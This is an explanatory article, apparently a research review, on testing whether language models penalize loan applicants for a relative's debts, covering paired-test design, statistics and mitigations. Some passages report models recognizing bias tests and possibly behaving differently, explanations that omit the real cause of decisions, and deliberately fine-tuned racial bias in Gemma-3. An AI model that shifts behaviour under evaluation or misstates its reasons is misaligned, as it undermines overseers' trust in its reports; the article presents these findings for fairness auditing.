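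Having a profile often mattered more than what was in it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 90.9% of the time with no profile, 80.1% with an advantaged one and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one. Abdullah X found something similar in Qwen 3.7 Max, which scored candidates about 3 to 6 points lower when given any surname. A test should therefore compare Daniel's default result with his result when a neutral fact about him is added.

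Earlier conversations can change a model's advice even when they contain no explicit profile. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real chatbot conversations before questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and salaries, and tested two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. In some areas, more than half of the questions got significantly different answers for Black and white users, or for women and men. The models recommended lower salaries for non-white users than for white users with the same qualifications, and higher salaries for women than for men.

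The researchers attribute these differences to how people write, though part of them could arise because different groups chatted about different subjects. Either way, an unrelated conversation changed the answer to a later question. Ruth's conversation about Daniel's creditors could also change later answers, but the study did not vary what users said about their relatives.

### The applicant's own traits

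Many more studies vary the applicant's own race, sex or education. They can't show whether models penalize people for their relatives or associates, but they show how much irrelevant facts affect decisions and how quickly an effect can change direction from one generation of models to the next.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested open models available in July 2024 on invented loan applicants who differed only in race. On average, the models were less likely to approve minority applicants or offered them worse terms. In one experiment with Mistral v0.3, the gap in interest rates was widest for credit scores below 600 and shrank as scores improved. If a relative's debts had a similar effect, they would hurt Ruth most when her own credit record was weak.

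Newer models mostly show the opposite pattern. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate applicants for credit, jobs and flats on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they rated Black applicants 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than white applicants, and women 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than men. White men without degrees received the lowest ratings in all three settings, about 3 to 4 points below Black women with degrees.

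Gaps this small matter only near a cut-off. The credit test involved a $10,000 loan and a $50,000 income, close to Ruth's case. White men without degrees scored 75.9 on average and Black women with degrees 78.8, so a bank that required 77 would treat the two groups differently, while one that required 60 would not. The prompt listed savings, debts and missed payments but didn't mention the applicant's family. The missing experiment would add a sentence about a brother who had either defaulted or moved to another city.

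Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that the direction of hiring bias reversed between generations of models, including within single model families. They compared 24,024 pairs of applications in each of 14 models. Hu and colleagues found no improvement in newer models, but the models they tested spanned only about a year. The admissions and sentencing results come from models that are now roughly two years old or older, so both the size and the direction of those effects could be different in current models.

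The type of decision also matters. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman, and swapped the labels so that each file appeared once under each sex. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time for favourable outcomes such as promotions and mortgages, and 48.7% of the time for unfavourable ones such as layoffs and evictions. A model that ignored Daniel's default when Ruth applied for a loan might still count it against her when a landlord asked which of two tenants to evict.

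Rozado also found that models picked the candidate listed first in 57.2% of the favourable decisions, so the order of the files mattered about as much as the candidate's sex.

### Learned associations

If models do penalize people for their associates, one possible reason is that they have learned from their training text that debt and crime run in families. A model would then treat Daniel's default as evidence about Ruth, much as a network-based credit score treats a friend's default as evidence about an applicant.

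Models clearly pick up such patterns. The biases that Hu and colleagues measured tended to match those earlier research had found in human courts, such as shorter sentences for women and longer ones for people with rural household registration. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones also tended to be more biased, as expected if they had learned both from the same records. Cook and Kazinnik point out that a model could instead absorb plain prejudice from its training text. They could not cleanly separate the two explanations, but they thought prejudice played a substantial part in their results.

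But a model can learn a pattern without using it in its decisions. Abdullah X also asked the models to guess from a surname alone whether someone had attended a prestigious university or what type of school they had gone to, by dividing 100 points among the possible answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status answers 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. It inferred status from every elite surname even when it could answer that a surname wasn't enough information. Yet its decisions about candidates with elite and common surnames were practically the same.

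Across the eight models, the strength of the association had little relation to the size of the effect on decisions (a correlation of 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but a finer comparison of 80 pairs of surnames across the models gave a correlation of only 0.07. So a test showing that a model predicts defaulters' siblings will default would not establish that it refuses them loans.

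These models' restraint with surnames may not extend to a relative's debts. Developers train models to avoid bias about race, sex and similar traits, and a model may treat social class the same way, but it may have had no comparable training about a brother's credit history.

### Leakage from one person to another

The second possible cause is semantic leakage, which doesn't depend on any assumption about families. An irrelevant word in the prompt shifts the model's output towards related ideas. For example, if the prompt describes someone who likes yellow, the model may give his job as school bus driver.

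In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested whether a word describing one person affects a model's answers about another. They gave nine models sentences such as "Henry likes koalas" and asked for Michael's favourite food. They then checked whether the answers were closer in meaning to koalas than answers to prompts that didn't mention koalas. In all nine models, this happened more often than chance would predict. In four, it happened more often when the sentence was about Henry than when it was about Michael.

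They found the same with gender stereotypes. When a prompt said only that someone was walking down the street, the models guessed that the person was female 14.2% of the time. When the person walked past something associated with women, such as a cosmetics shop, this rose to 34.8%. Across all the stereotypes they tested, being near something had 73% of the effect of using it.

If decisions work like this, the words "defaulted" and "written off" could lower Ruth's rating just by being in her file. The sentences GLM 4 gave partly fit this explanation, because they were shorter by similar amounts whether it was the defendant, the victim or the defender who had no savings. But they were longer when the judge had no savings, which leakage doesn't easily explain.

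The koala experiment is also very different from a loan decision. It used very short prompts. Eight of the nine models were small open ones with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt contains no information about Michael, so a model has little except Henry's koalas to base its answer on. Ruth's file contains her income and six years of repayments, so stray words may affect the decision less.

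### Invented facts about the user

A model might also draw a false conclusion about Ruth from a fact about Daniel. If she sends him money "for the collectors", the model could wrongly infer that she co-signed his loan or is in debt herself. Her rating would then fall, and a bank employee who read the model's notes might think the decision was reasonable because it would appear to be based on her own record.

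Models often invent facts about users when a task leaves room for it. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and asked for things like a gift idea, a letter of recommendation and a description of the user's flat. Another model judged whether the three facts supported each statement about the user. It found 35% to 49% of the statements unsupported, depending on which model wrote them, including 35% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38.5% for GPT-5.5. Roughly three quarters of the unsupported statements had no basis, and the rest relied on stereotypes.

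These rates would probably be lower for a loan application. Describing a stranger's flat from three facts requires invention, and 59% of statements on that task were unsupported, compared with 27% for gifts. The study didn't examine claims about users' relatives or decisions based on invented facts. The letter of recommendation is the task closest to a real decision, since invented details could affect whether someone gets a job.

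Models may also accumulate invented facts in memory. In a small trial with only two fictional users and eight rounds of conversation, most of the models added about 5 to 15 new inferences per round, and those that added them fastest rarely removed any. But the instructions told the models to keep what they had already stored. If an assistant's memory worked this way, a wrong guess in March that Ruth was liable for Daniel's loan could still be stored in June.

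### Results that would show a penalty, or none

The basic evidence would be an associate penalty that held for many applicants and several wordings. Two additions to the file would help to identify its cause:

| Cause of the penalty | If the defaulter is a stranger | If the file states that Ruth owes nothing on Daniel's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Learned association | Little or no penalty | Penalty remains |
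| Leakage | Similar penalty | Penalty remains |
| Invented liability | Little or no penalty | Penalty mostly disappears |

The stranger could be someone Ruth says she read about in the news. If his default hurt her as much as Daniel's did, the model would be reacting to the words about a default and not to the family tie. More than one cause could operate at once, so real results might fall between these patterns.

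A small study can easily miss a real penalty, so failing to find one does not show that none exists. To rule out a penalty, the average change would have to be reliably smaller than a limit chosen in advance, as it was for surnames in five of Abdullah X's eight models. It would also have to stay that small for people with thin files or borderline scores, and in decisions such as evictions. The models' own explanations would not be enough, since the model in *Biases in the Blind Spot* cited a credit score as the reason for a refusal that depended on grammar.

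Researchers testing agents would also have to check whether reading about Daniel's default led the agent to request more documents, make costlier recommendations or search his court records. None of these experiments measured such effects.

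## How to test a model or an agent for an associate penalty

The missing experiment on relatives and friends would cost very little. Abdullah X collected 8,256 model responses about Chilean surnames for roughly $7, including the cost of fixing problems. Choosing comparisons that show why a model's decisions change is harder.

### Versions of the application

The test starts with the two applications that define the associate penalty. In one, Ruth writes in the comments box that Daniel moved to Denver, and in the other, she writes that he defaulted on a loan. To find out what causes a penalty, a researcher can repeat the comparison, attributing the same two facts first to a stranger Ruth read about, then to Ruth herself, and then to Daniel as the co-signer of her loan. The results in this table are invented.

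| Person in the sentence | Approved if the person moved | Approved if the person defaulted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, with no part in the loan | 90% | 78% | −12 points |
| A stranger | 90% | 87% | −3 points |
| Ruth | 90% | 50% | −40 points |
| Daniel, as co-signer | 94% | 64% | −30 points |

The stranger's default tests for leakage, in which irrelevant words affect a model's output. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) measured this leakage in 13 leading models. In the table, Ruth loses 3 points even when the default is by someone she has never met. The other 9 points she loses depend on Daniel being her brother.

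The researcher can gauge the size of the associate penalty by comparing it with the penalty for a default by Ruth herself. For that version, the researcher also has to change her repayment history, because a default would contradict her six years without a missed payment. This extra edit makes the comparison rougher than the others.

The co-signer version tests whether the model responds to Daniel's default when it matters. If approvals didn't fall, the model would be making a mistake, and a penalty of zero in the first row might only mean that the model overlooks the comments box. The co-signer version also needs its own neutral version, because a co-signer with no known problems can make approval more likely.

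Even the neutral fact needs checking. Chen and colleagues found that words they had chosen as gender-neutral still moved models slightly towards female pronouns. A safer test would use several neutral facts about Daniel, such as that he moved, turned 40 or plays the guitar, and include one version with no added sentence.

The researcher can then replace the brother in turn with a cousin, a close friend, a colleague, a former flatmate and someone who is only a contact in Ruth's phone. The penalty should shrink as the tie weakens if the model treats the default as evidence about Ruth, but stay about the same if the cause is leakage.

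Reporting the gap between the largest and smallest of these six penalties is misleading, Morla and colleagues explain, because with typical random variation the range of six scores is, on average, about 2.25 times as large as the difference between two. In an early draft of their paper, they treated a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity, when chance explained nearly all of it. A better method is to rank the relationships by closeness in advance and test whether the penalty declines in that order.

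### Three measures

The change in the approval rate is the most important measure, because it is closest to what happens to applicants. But a model may lower Ruth's score without refusing her, so the researcher should record the score too. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found such a pattern in simulated hiring committees of language models. The committees gave candidates from top-tier universities higher scores than otherwise identical candidates from third-tier ones, although hire rates differed by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

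A tester can also express the associate penalty as a share of the effect of the applicant's own default. In the table, this is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. The share makes it easier to compare models that differ in strictness. A 4-point associate penalty is a third of the effect in a lenient model that takes off 12 points for the applicant's own default, but a tenth in a strict model that takes off 40.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, used a similar scale for three AI systems that decided consumer complaints. The systems responded 49 to 387 times as strongly to changes in relevant facts as to changes in writing style. The share is meaningless when the applicant's own default has almost no effect, so researchers should report the two effects alongside it.

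### Random variation

Some pairs of decisions will differ even if Daniel's default has no effect, because models vary from run to run. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a medical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Its decisions, such as whether to admit the patient, differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs on the same case. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

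They also work out what this variation does to the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes. For one applicant,

expected flip rate = average flip rate between identical runs + (change in approval probability)²

Suppose Ruth's chance of approval is 90% with the neutral sentence and 78% with the sentence about the default. Two identical runs then differ 18% of the time with the neutral sentence and 34.3% with the other, an average of 26.2%. When one run uses each sentence, the decisions differ 27.6% of the time, which is only 1.4 percentage points (0.12²) more. The flip rate alone would hardly reveal the 12-point penalty, but the direction of the flips would, because the decision goes from approval to refusal in 19.8% of pairs and from refusal to approval in 7.8%.

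Researchers can reduce this variation by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most likely output. In the medical tests, this made three of four locally run models fully consistent, but a model hosted by an outside company still varied. If the bank's system uses random sampling, the test should too, because at temperature zero a tiny shift in probability can turn every approval of a borderline applicant into a refusal.

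### Number of applicants

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, compares the two directions of flips and ignores pairs in which the decision stayed the same. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) traces the usual formula for its sample size to a 1987 paper by Connor. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the formula is

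pairs needed = (1.96 × √f + 0.84 × √(f − d²))² ÷ d²

where f is the share of pairs that flip and d is the net drop in approvals. Suppose 10% of pairs flip, 7.5% from approval to refusal and 2.5% from refusal to approval. The net drop is 5 points, and the formula gives (0.620 + 0.262)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 312 pairs. Noisier models and smaller penalties require more:

| Net drop in approvals | Pairs that flip | Pairs needed |
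|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 27.6% | about 150 |
| 5 points | 10% | about 312 |
| 5 points | 20% | about 625 |
| 3 points | 10% | about 870 |
| 2 points | 10% | about 1,960 |

So a study large enough to find a 5-point penalty could easily miss the 3-point effect of the stranger's default.

The 312 pairs must come from 312 different applicants. Running Ruth's file 312 times would measure her own penalty quite precisely but reveal little about anyone else's. One run of each version per applicant is enough to estimate the average, but a claim about one person requires many runs of that person's file. The lending part of Morla and colleagues' benchmark has only 12 profiles, far too few to detect an average penalty of this size reliably.

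Showing that a model has no meaningful penalty takes a similar number of applicants. If the true penalty is zero and the decision still flips in 10% of pairs, testing about 343 applicants gives an 80% chance of showing that the average change is smaller than 5 percentage points in either direction.

Testers should report results for borderline applicants separately. In the medical tests, 75 of 96 combinations of case and decision came out the same way in all ten runs, so the variation between runs came from the other 21. An average penalty of 5 points could mean no penalty for two thirds of applicants and a 15-point penalty for the third who are close to the cut-off.

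### Checking that the test works

To check whether a test can detect an associate penalty, a researcher can plant one, for example by instructing the model to approve fewer people whose siblings have defaulted. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in rankings of medical patients in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). Their method measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less.

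The paper also describes a mistake in one of its side experiments. Rewording the instructions seemed to create a gap of 0.32 rating points between Black and white applicants, but the two groups' names had appeared on different applications. Comparing ratings of the same applications reduced the gap to 0.01. Every applicant in the test should therefore appear in every version.

If software writes the versions, someone has to check that it changed only the detail being tested. Priest prompted a model to rewrite complaints in different styles without changing any facts. Two other models then checked the rewrites. One flagged 3.3% of them as changing a fact that could affect the decision, and the other flagged 11.7%.

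### Testing an agent

An agent may learn of Daniel's default from a saved memory, an email from his creditors or a note in Ruth's contact list. The researcher can put the same fact in each of these places and ask the agent to find Ruth a car loan and apply for it.

*Remembered as Brief* offers a good design for testing the effects of memory. The models write some of the memories themselves, and one version adds irrelevant lines to check whether extra length alone changes an answer.

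An agent that ignored its memory would pass such a test but be much less useful. *PersistBench* (2026) checks for this by including memories that should help with the question. The researcher could also ask the agent whether Ruth should lend Daniel $500, since his default is relevant to that decision.

The researcher should record whether the agent opened each email or contact. If the agent never read the creditors' email, an unchanged decision doesn't show that it would have ignored the default.

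The final decision is only one of the outcomes to compare between the neutral and adverse versions:

- Searches, such as looking up Daniel in court records or looking only for lenders that accept poor credit.
- The settings the agent chooses when it uses a tool, such as the loan amount or the highest acceptable interest rate. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), agents made more errors in their tool calls when they had access to personal memories.
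- Questions to Ruth and requests for more documents.
- Warnings, such as advice not to borrow at all.
- Refusals to continue. Researchers should count these as results, because discarding them as missing data could hide the worst treatment.

Final decisions can hide differences in how agents assess candidates. In Zhao and colleagues' hiring committees, agents running on one OpenAI model privately flagged signs of a career gap for 94% of candidates who had one and 32% of those who did not, although hire rates were similar. But the researchers had told the agents to fill in these private assessments, and the agents only proposed investigations but did not carry them out. Morla and colleagues likewise let models request more information without supplying it, and found no significant differences between groups.

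A more realistic test would give the agent working tools in a closed environment, where the same search always returns the same result. Suppose Daniel's default leads the agent to search court records, and the agent drops Ruth's application because of what it finds. The search is then part of how the default harmed her, so the researcher shouldn't correct for it.

### Why the model's reasons are not enough

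It would be easier to read the model's reasoning and look for Daniel's name. *Biases in the Blind Spot* shows how much this can miss. Its automated method searches for unverbalized biases, which are facts that change a model's decisions but that the model rarely gives as reasons. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests facts that might affect decisions.
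2. For each suggested fact, a model writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasizes the fact and one that removes it. Another model filters out facts whose versions differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and McNemar's test compares the flips. The more facts the method tests, the stronger the evidence it requires for each, because testing many facts produces false alarms.
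4. Another model reads the reasoning behind the decisions that flipped. The bias counts as unverbalized if the reasoning cites the fact in at most 30% of them.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others, but its explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and as acceptable in the other. All the unverbalized gender and race effects favoured women and minorities. To check their method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, and the method detected 85% of the hidden biases.

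Without changes, though, the method could miss an associate penalty. It drops any fact that the model often cites, so it would not flag a model that openly refused Ruth because of Daniel. It also counts a fact as cited even when the model dismisses it. If a model wrote that Daniel's default was irrelevant but still refused Ruth more often because of it, the method could miss the penalty.

A test for an associate penalty should first measure the penalty, then sort the refusals by whether the model's stated reasons cite the sibling's loan default, dismiss it or don't mention it. If siblings' defaults lowered the approval rate among 312 applicants by 5 percentage points, about 16 fewer people would get a loan. If the model cited the sibling in only four refusals, most of that harm would be missing from its explanations.

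The method also tests only the facts that someone suggests. None of the biases found with it concerns a relative or friend, but researchers can add facts about relatives and friends to the list to be tested.

### Why word-association tests are no substitute

Another shortcut is to test what a model associates with defaulters' families. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models to assign each of several words to one of two people or groups, such as Julia or Ben. A model that assigned every word about weddings to Julia and every word about offices to Ben scored 1, the maximum for stereotyping. A similar test could ask a model to assign "reliable" and "reckless" to either a defaulter's sister or a teacher's sister.

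In eight models available by early 2024, this score predicted biased decisions better than an older measure based on numerical representations of words. But the biases in decisions were weaker than the associations. The researchers also designed the decisions to match the associations, by having models compare two people with little else to distinguish them. In one task, the model decided which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one.

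In Abdullah X's surname experiment, newer models' associations between surnames and schooling did not reliably predict their decisions when they scored one candidate at a time and had relevant evidence about each. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, showed a 53.6-point gap between elite and common surnames when it had to guess people's schooling, but only a 0.05-point gap when it scored otherwise identical candidates. The measured association also depended on whether the model had to guess. GPT-5.4 Mini showed a 40.8-point gap when it did, but always answered that a surname was not enough information when it had that option.

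A weak association doesn't rule out a penalty either, because leakage could lower Ruth's score even if the model associates nothing in particular with defaulters' sisters. Association tests are more useful after a paired test has found a penalty, when they can help explain it.

### Artificial files and models that recognize a test

A paired test is informative only if the model behaves as it would with real applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to rank sets of four applications that were identical except for the names, with ties allowed. The models ranked the applications as tied every time. They also did this when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties were not specific to race. When the models were asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, 89% of their answers described a fairness or bias test. That share was only 2% when the applications also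 differed in quality.

The researcher should therefore show the model each version of Ruth's file in a separate conversation and use applicants who differ in many ways. A later question can check whether the model suspected a test, but it should be open-ended, because when the models had to choose from a list of purposes, they picked a fairness test for 74% of disguised sets that contained no contrast between demographic groups.

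If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the result could be distorted in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions have no real consequences. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much the same as usual.

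The two findings may be compatible, since an explicit announcement probably influences a model more than a passing suspicion does. A researcher could add the announcement to some of the files. If the announcement shrank the penalty, the main test might understate it wherever the model had suspected a test.

The sentence about Daniel is also more explicit than most real evidence. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a model may ignore a stated label but react to subtler clues in real records. Another version of the file should therefore replace the sentence with monthly transfers of $200 marked "for the collectors". The matching neutral version should have the same transfers with a harmless note, because the payments themselves reduce what Ruth can afford.

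Real documents are a better starting point than invented ones. Zhao and colleagues built their candidates from real CVs, and Priest used real complaints from a US government database. A lender could take past applications, remove the names and add invented relatives. It should then test its whole system, because its rules and staff might correct any penalty from the model or make it worse.

### Who decides what is relevant

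The test measures the size of a penalty, but someone still has to judge whether it is acceptable. *Biases in the Blind Spot* leaves this judgment to whoever uses its method. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests whether agents disclose personal information inappropriately, acknowledges that views of what is appropriate may vary between cultures, organisations and users.

Hardly anyone would object to a bank considering a co-signer's default, and few would defend penalizing Ruth for the default of someone who is merely a contact in her phone. The disputed cases lie between these. If Daniel lived with Ruth and she paid some of his bills, the bank could argue that his default makes him likely to ask her for more money. Ruth could answer that the bank should subtract only what she actually pays. The law settles some of these disputes, such as when an American lender may ask about a spouse's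 debts, but not most.

Before seeing any results, whoever runs the test should therefore write down which facts the model may use. Priest did this for complaints, classing the evidence a customer cited as relevant to the decision, and vocabulary and politeness as irrelevant. A lender that wrote the list alone could class any fact as relevant if penalizing it was profitable, so borrowers or a consumer organisation should write one too. Where the lists differ, the researcher can report the result under both. For example, a 6-point penalty for having a brother in default at the same address might count as reasonable caution under the lender's list and as a failure under the borrowers'.

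## Can filtering or training remove the penalty?

Suppose the lender and the borrowers agree that Daniel's default should not affect Ruth's car loan, but a paired test finds that it lowers her chance of approval by 12 percentage points. The lender can keep the default away from the model, tell the model to ignore it, or change the model itself. The studies described here tested such remedies for the effects of an applicant's own race or sex, or of an assistant's memories of its user. None measured an associate penalty, so it is untested whether their results apply to one.

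### Removing the information

The simplest remedy is to delete the sentence about Daniel before the model reads Ruth's file. But her bank statement would still show the monthly transfers marked "for the collectors", and the model could infer the deleted information from them.

Removing an applicant's race from an application can leave part of a racial penalty in place if the applicant's name still suggests their race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real mortgage applications and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The researchers then left race out and added names that most Americans associate with one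 group or the other. The gaps shrank to 1.3 points for approvals (15% of the original gap) and 0.10 points for interest rates (29%).

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the same problem in hiring. They added one line to anonymized CVs listing membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one, and that line alone biased the models' decisions about whom to interview.

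Deletion can also remove facts that the bank needs, such as a co-signer's debts. A more careful filter would keep the financial consequence and remove the mention of the relative. For example, it could replace the transfer to Daniel with "regular payment, $200". The model could then subtract the payment from Ruth's income, but its input wouldn't show that her brother is in debt. Someone would still have to decide which facts have financial consequences.

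### Restricting which memories reach a task

An assistant with user memory can filter facts when it saves them or when it retrieves them. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for filtering them at the saving stage. Before saving a fact, the system invents three future requests. The fact should help with the first and make no difference to the second. Using it for the third would be risky because something has changed, such as the person the request is about. A model answers each request with and without the fact, and other models judge whether the fact improved or harmed the answer.

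Users marked 1,079 possible memories as worth saving or not. ConMem made the right choice for 75.2% of them, barely better than the 72.2% it would have scored by saving everything. It rejected only 39% of the memories that users did not want.

ConMem usually missed the two kinds of mistake that matter most for Ruth. It rejected only 4 of 31 memories that an assistant would apply in the wrong context, and 5 of 15 that confused the user with someone else. In the paper's example of that confusion, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant records that the user is vegetarian. The same error would record Daniel's default as Ruth's.

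Even a perfect filter at this stage would not suit Ruth, because she wants the assistant to remember Daniel's debts when she asks how to help him. The assistant therefore has to decide at each request whether to use that memory. Removing false memories would not be enough either. In a preliminary test in *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026), adding accurate, relevant memories lowered a model's accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%.

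The paper's own method, MemAdapter, lets the model see the memories but limits what each one may affect. It first generates hypothetical tasks in which a memory might come up and determines what the memory could justify in each. It then writes an instruction for the current task and checks the answer against that instruction. For Ruth's car loan, the instruction might allow the assistant to use Daniel's debts to estimate her monthly budget, but not to judge her reliability.

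The table compares methods on a memory system called A-MEM. The first column of figures is the failure rate when a memory from one area of life should not affect another, and the second is the failure rate when a memory should help.

| Method | Wrong use of a memory | Missed use of a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 37.0% | 2.0% |
| Instruction not to defer to the user's past views | 35.5% | 4.0% |
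| Self-ReCheck, which filters out unnecessary memories | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Dynamic Partition, which groups memories by subject | 38.0% | 3.0% |
| MemGate, which admits memories according to the request | 37.0% | 3.0% |
| MemAdapter | 32.5% | 4.0% |

Self-ReCheck prevented the most leakage between areas of life, but it also caused the most failures to use helpful memories. With MemAdapter, the model wrongly deferred to the user's earlier beliefs 55.5% of the time, down from 79.5%. But MemAdapter only slightly reduced leakage, which is closer to Ruth's problem.

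### Telling the model to ignore it

An instruction is easy to add to a prompt and can reduce racial gaps in a model's decisions. Bowen and colleagues repeated their mortgage experiment with the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap between Black and white applicants disappeared, and the interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws did less, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

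The instruction about bias had two side effects. Suggested rates for white applicants fell by about 0.11 points, and their credit scores, which are a legitimate factor, had about 8% less influence on the rate.

Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions can fail under realistic conditions. They tried four anti-bias instructions, including a legal reminder and detailed fairness principles. The models showed little bias in simple tests, but when the researchers added a company's name, a description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and their written reasoning did not reveal this bias.

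The mortgage prompt was a short list of loan facts, so it resembles the simple tests more than a bank's real system. A lender would have to test its instruction with its full guidebook and documents. The instruction should also name the fact to ignore, because a model told to "use no bias" may not treat a brother's default as a source of bias.

### Training on matched pairs

A developer can instead train the model on pairs of files that should receive the same decision. One file mentions that Daniel defaulted, the other that he moved to Denver, and training penalizes any difference:

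loss = error in the decisions + λ × (approval rate with default − approval rate with move)²

The number λ sets how much equal treatment counts. With approval rates of 78% and 90%, the second term is λ × 0.0144. The first term is necessary because a model that refused everyone would also treat the two files equally.

An experiment with the opposite aim provides some evidence that such training can work. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, trained Google's open model Gemma-3 on 500 pairs of mortgage applications to refuse applicants with Black-associated names while treating those with white-associated names as before. The bias carried over to 500 new pairs with different names and finances, so a small number of matched pairs can change how a model treats people it has not seen. But the new pairs used the same task and format, and learning to penalize one group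 may be easier than learning to ignore many kinds of relative.

### Preference training

In preference training, the model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. Suppose Ruth's file mentions Daniel's default, and the bank would charge her 7% if he had merely moved. A training pair could look like this:

| | Response | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Approve. She has made 72 payments on time and can afford the instalments. | 7% |
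| Rejected | Approve with caution. A default in the family suggests a higher risk. | 9% |

A reward that favours equal treatment would subtract the gap between the rate offered and the rate on the neutral file:

reward = quality of the response − |rate offered − rate on the neutral file|

If both responses have a quality of 5, the first scores 5 and the second scores 3. The standard formula converts this difference of 2 into a probability that the first is better, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. Training then makes responses like the first more likely. The developer has to set the neutral rate in advance, because otherwise the model could close the gap by charging everyone 9%.

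Automatic judges are a doubtful source for the quality score. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own questions, written with and without their saved memories. When they had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45.0% of the time, while a GPT-5.2 judge chose it 67.2% of the time. An assistant trained on that judge's choices would probably use memories more than people want.

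The researchers therefore trained a reward model on the participants' own choices. It correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people outside its training data, compared with 58.1% for the GPT-5.2 judge. The reward model's accuracy is close to the limit, because participants who repeated the task three days later made the same choice in only 73.9% of such cases. Two of the features it learned concern unjustified assumptions about the user, which could help Ruth. But its two most influential features were the number of headings in an answer and the answer's length, so an assistant trained on it might simply write longer answers. The researchers have not yet used it to train an assistant.

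Users can also miss the penalty when they say which responses they prefer. Ruth might like a considerate answer that mentions Daniel's troubles, without knowing that the assistant would have found her a cheaper loan if the file had said instead that he moved to Denver. Whoever judges the responses needs to see how the model responds to both versions of the file.

### Editing internal representations

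As a model reads a file, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A trait such as race often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so a developer can try to remove its influence while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks did this in three steps:

1. They ran the model on invented cases that differed in race or sex, and took the difference between the groups' average activations as the direction for that trait.
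2. They found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
3. When the model read a real CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint. If one group averaged 3 and the other −1, for example, every file would be set to 1.

This method reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all cases, even with the realistic details that had made the instructions fail. It also worked when the only clue was a college. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. The method requires access to a model's internals, so a bank that rents a closed model can't use it without the developer's help.

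In Ruth's case, a developer could compare the model's activations on files in which a brother defaulted with those on files in which he moved. The resulting direction might represent defaults by brothers or default in general. If it represents default in general, the edit would also make the model less sensitive to missed payments by Ruth herself or by a co-signer. To check this, a developer would need to switch the edit on and run the comparison rows described in the section on testing.

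### Fair decisions and hidden bias

A model may pass a paired test and still contain the information that would produce a penalty. Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but don't write on its behalf, studied this in Gemma-3. In 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name, the model approved 27.27% of applicants with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, with 12 favoring the white-associated name and 10 favoring the Black-associated name.

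Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer until the last, where it almost vanished. The researchers multiplied this difference and added it to the middle layers while the model read applications with white-associated names. With the largest multiplier, the model refused nearly all of the 32 applications it had previously approved.

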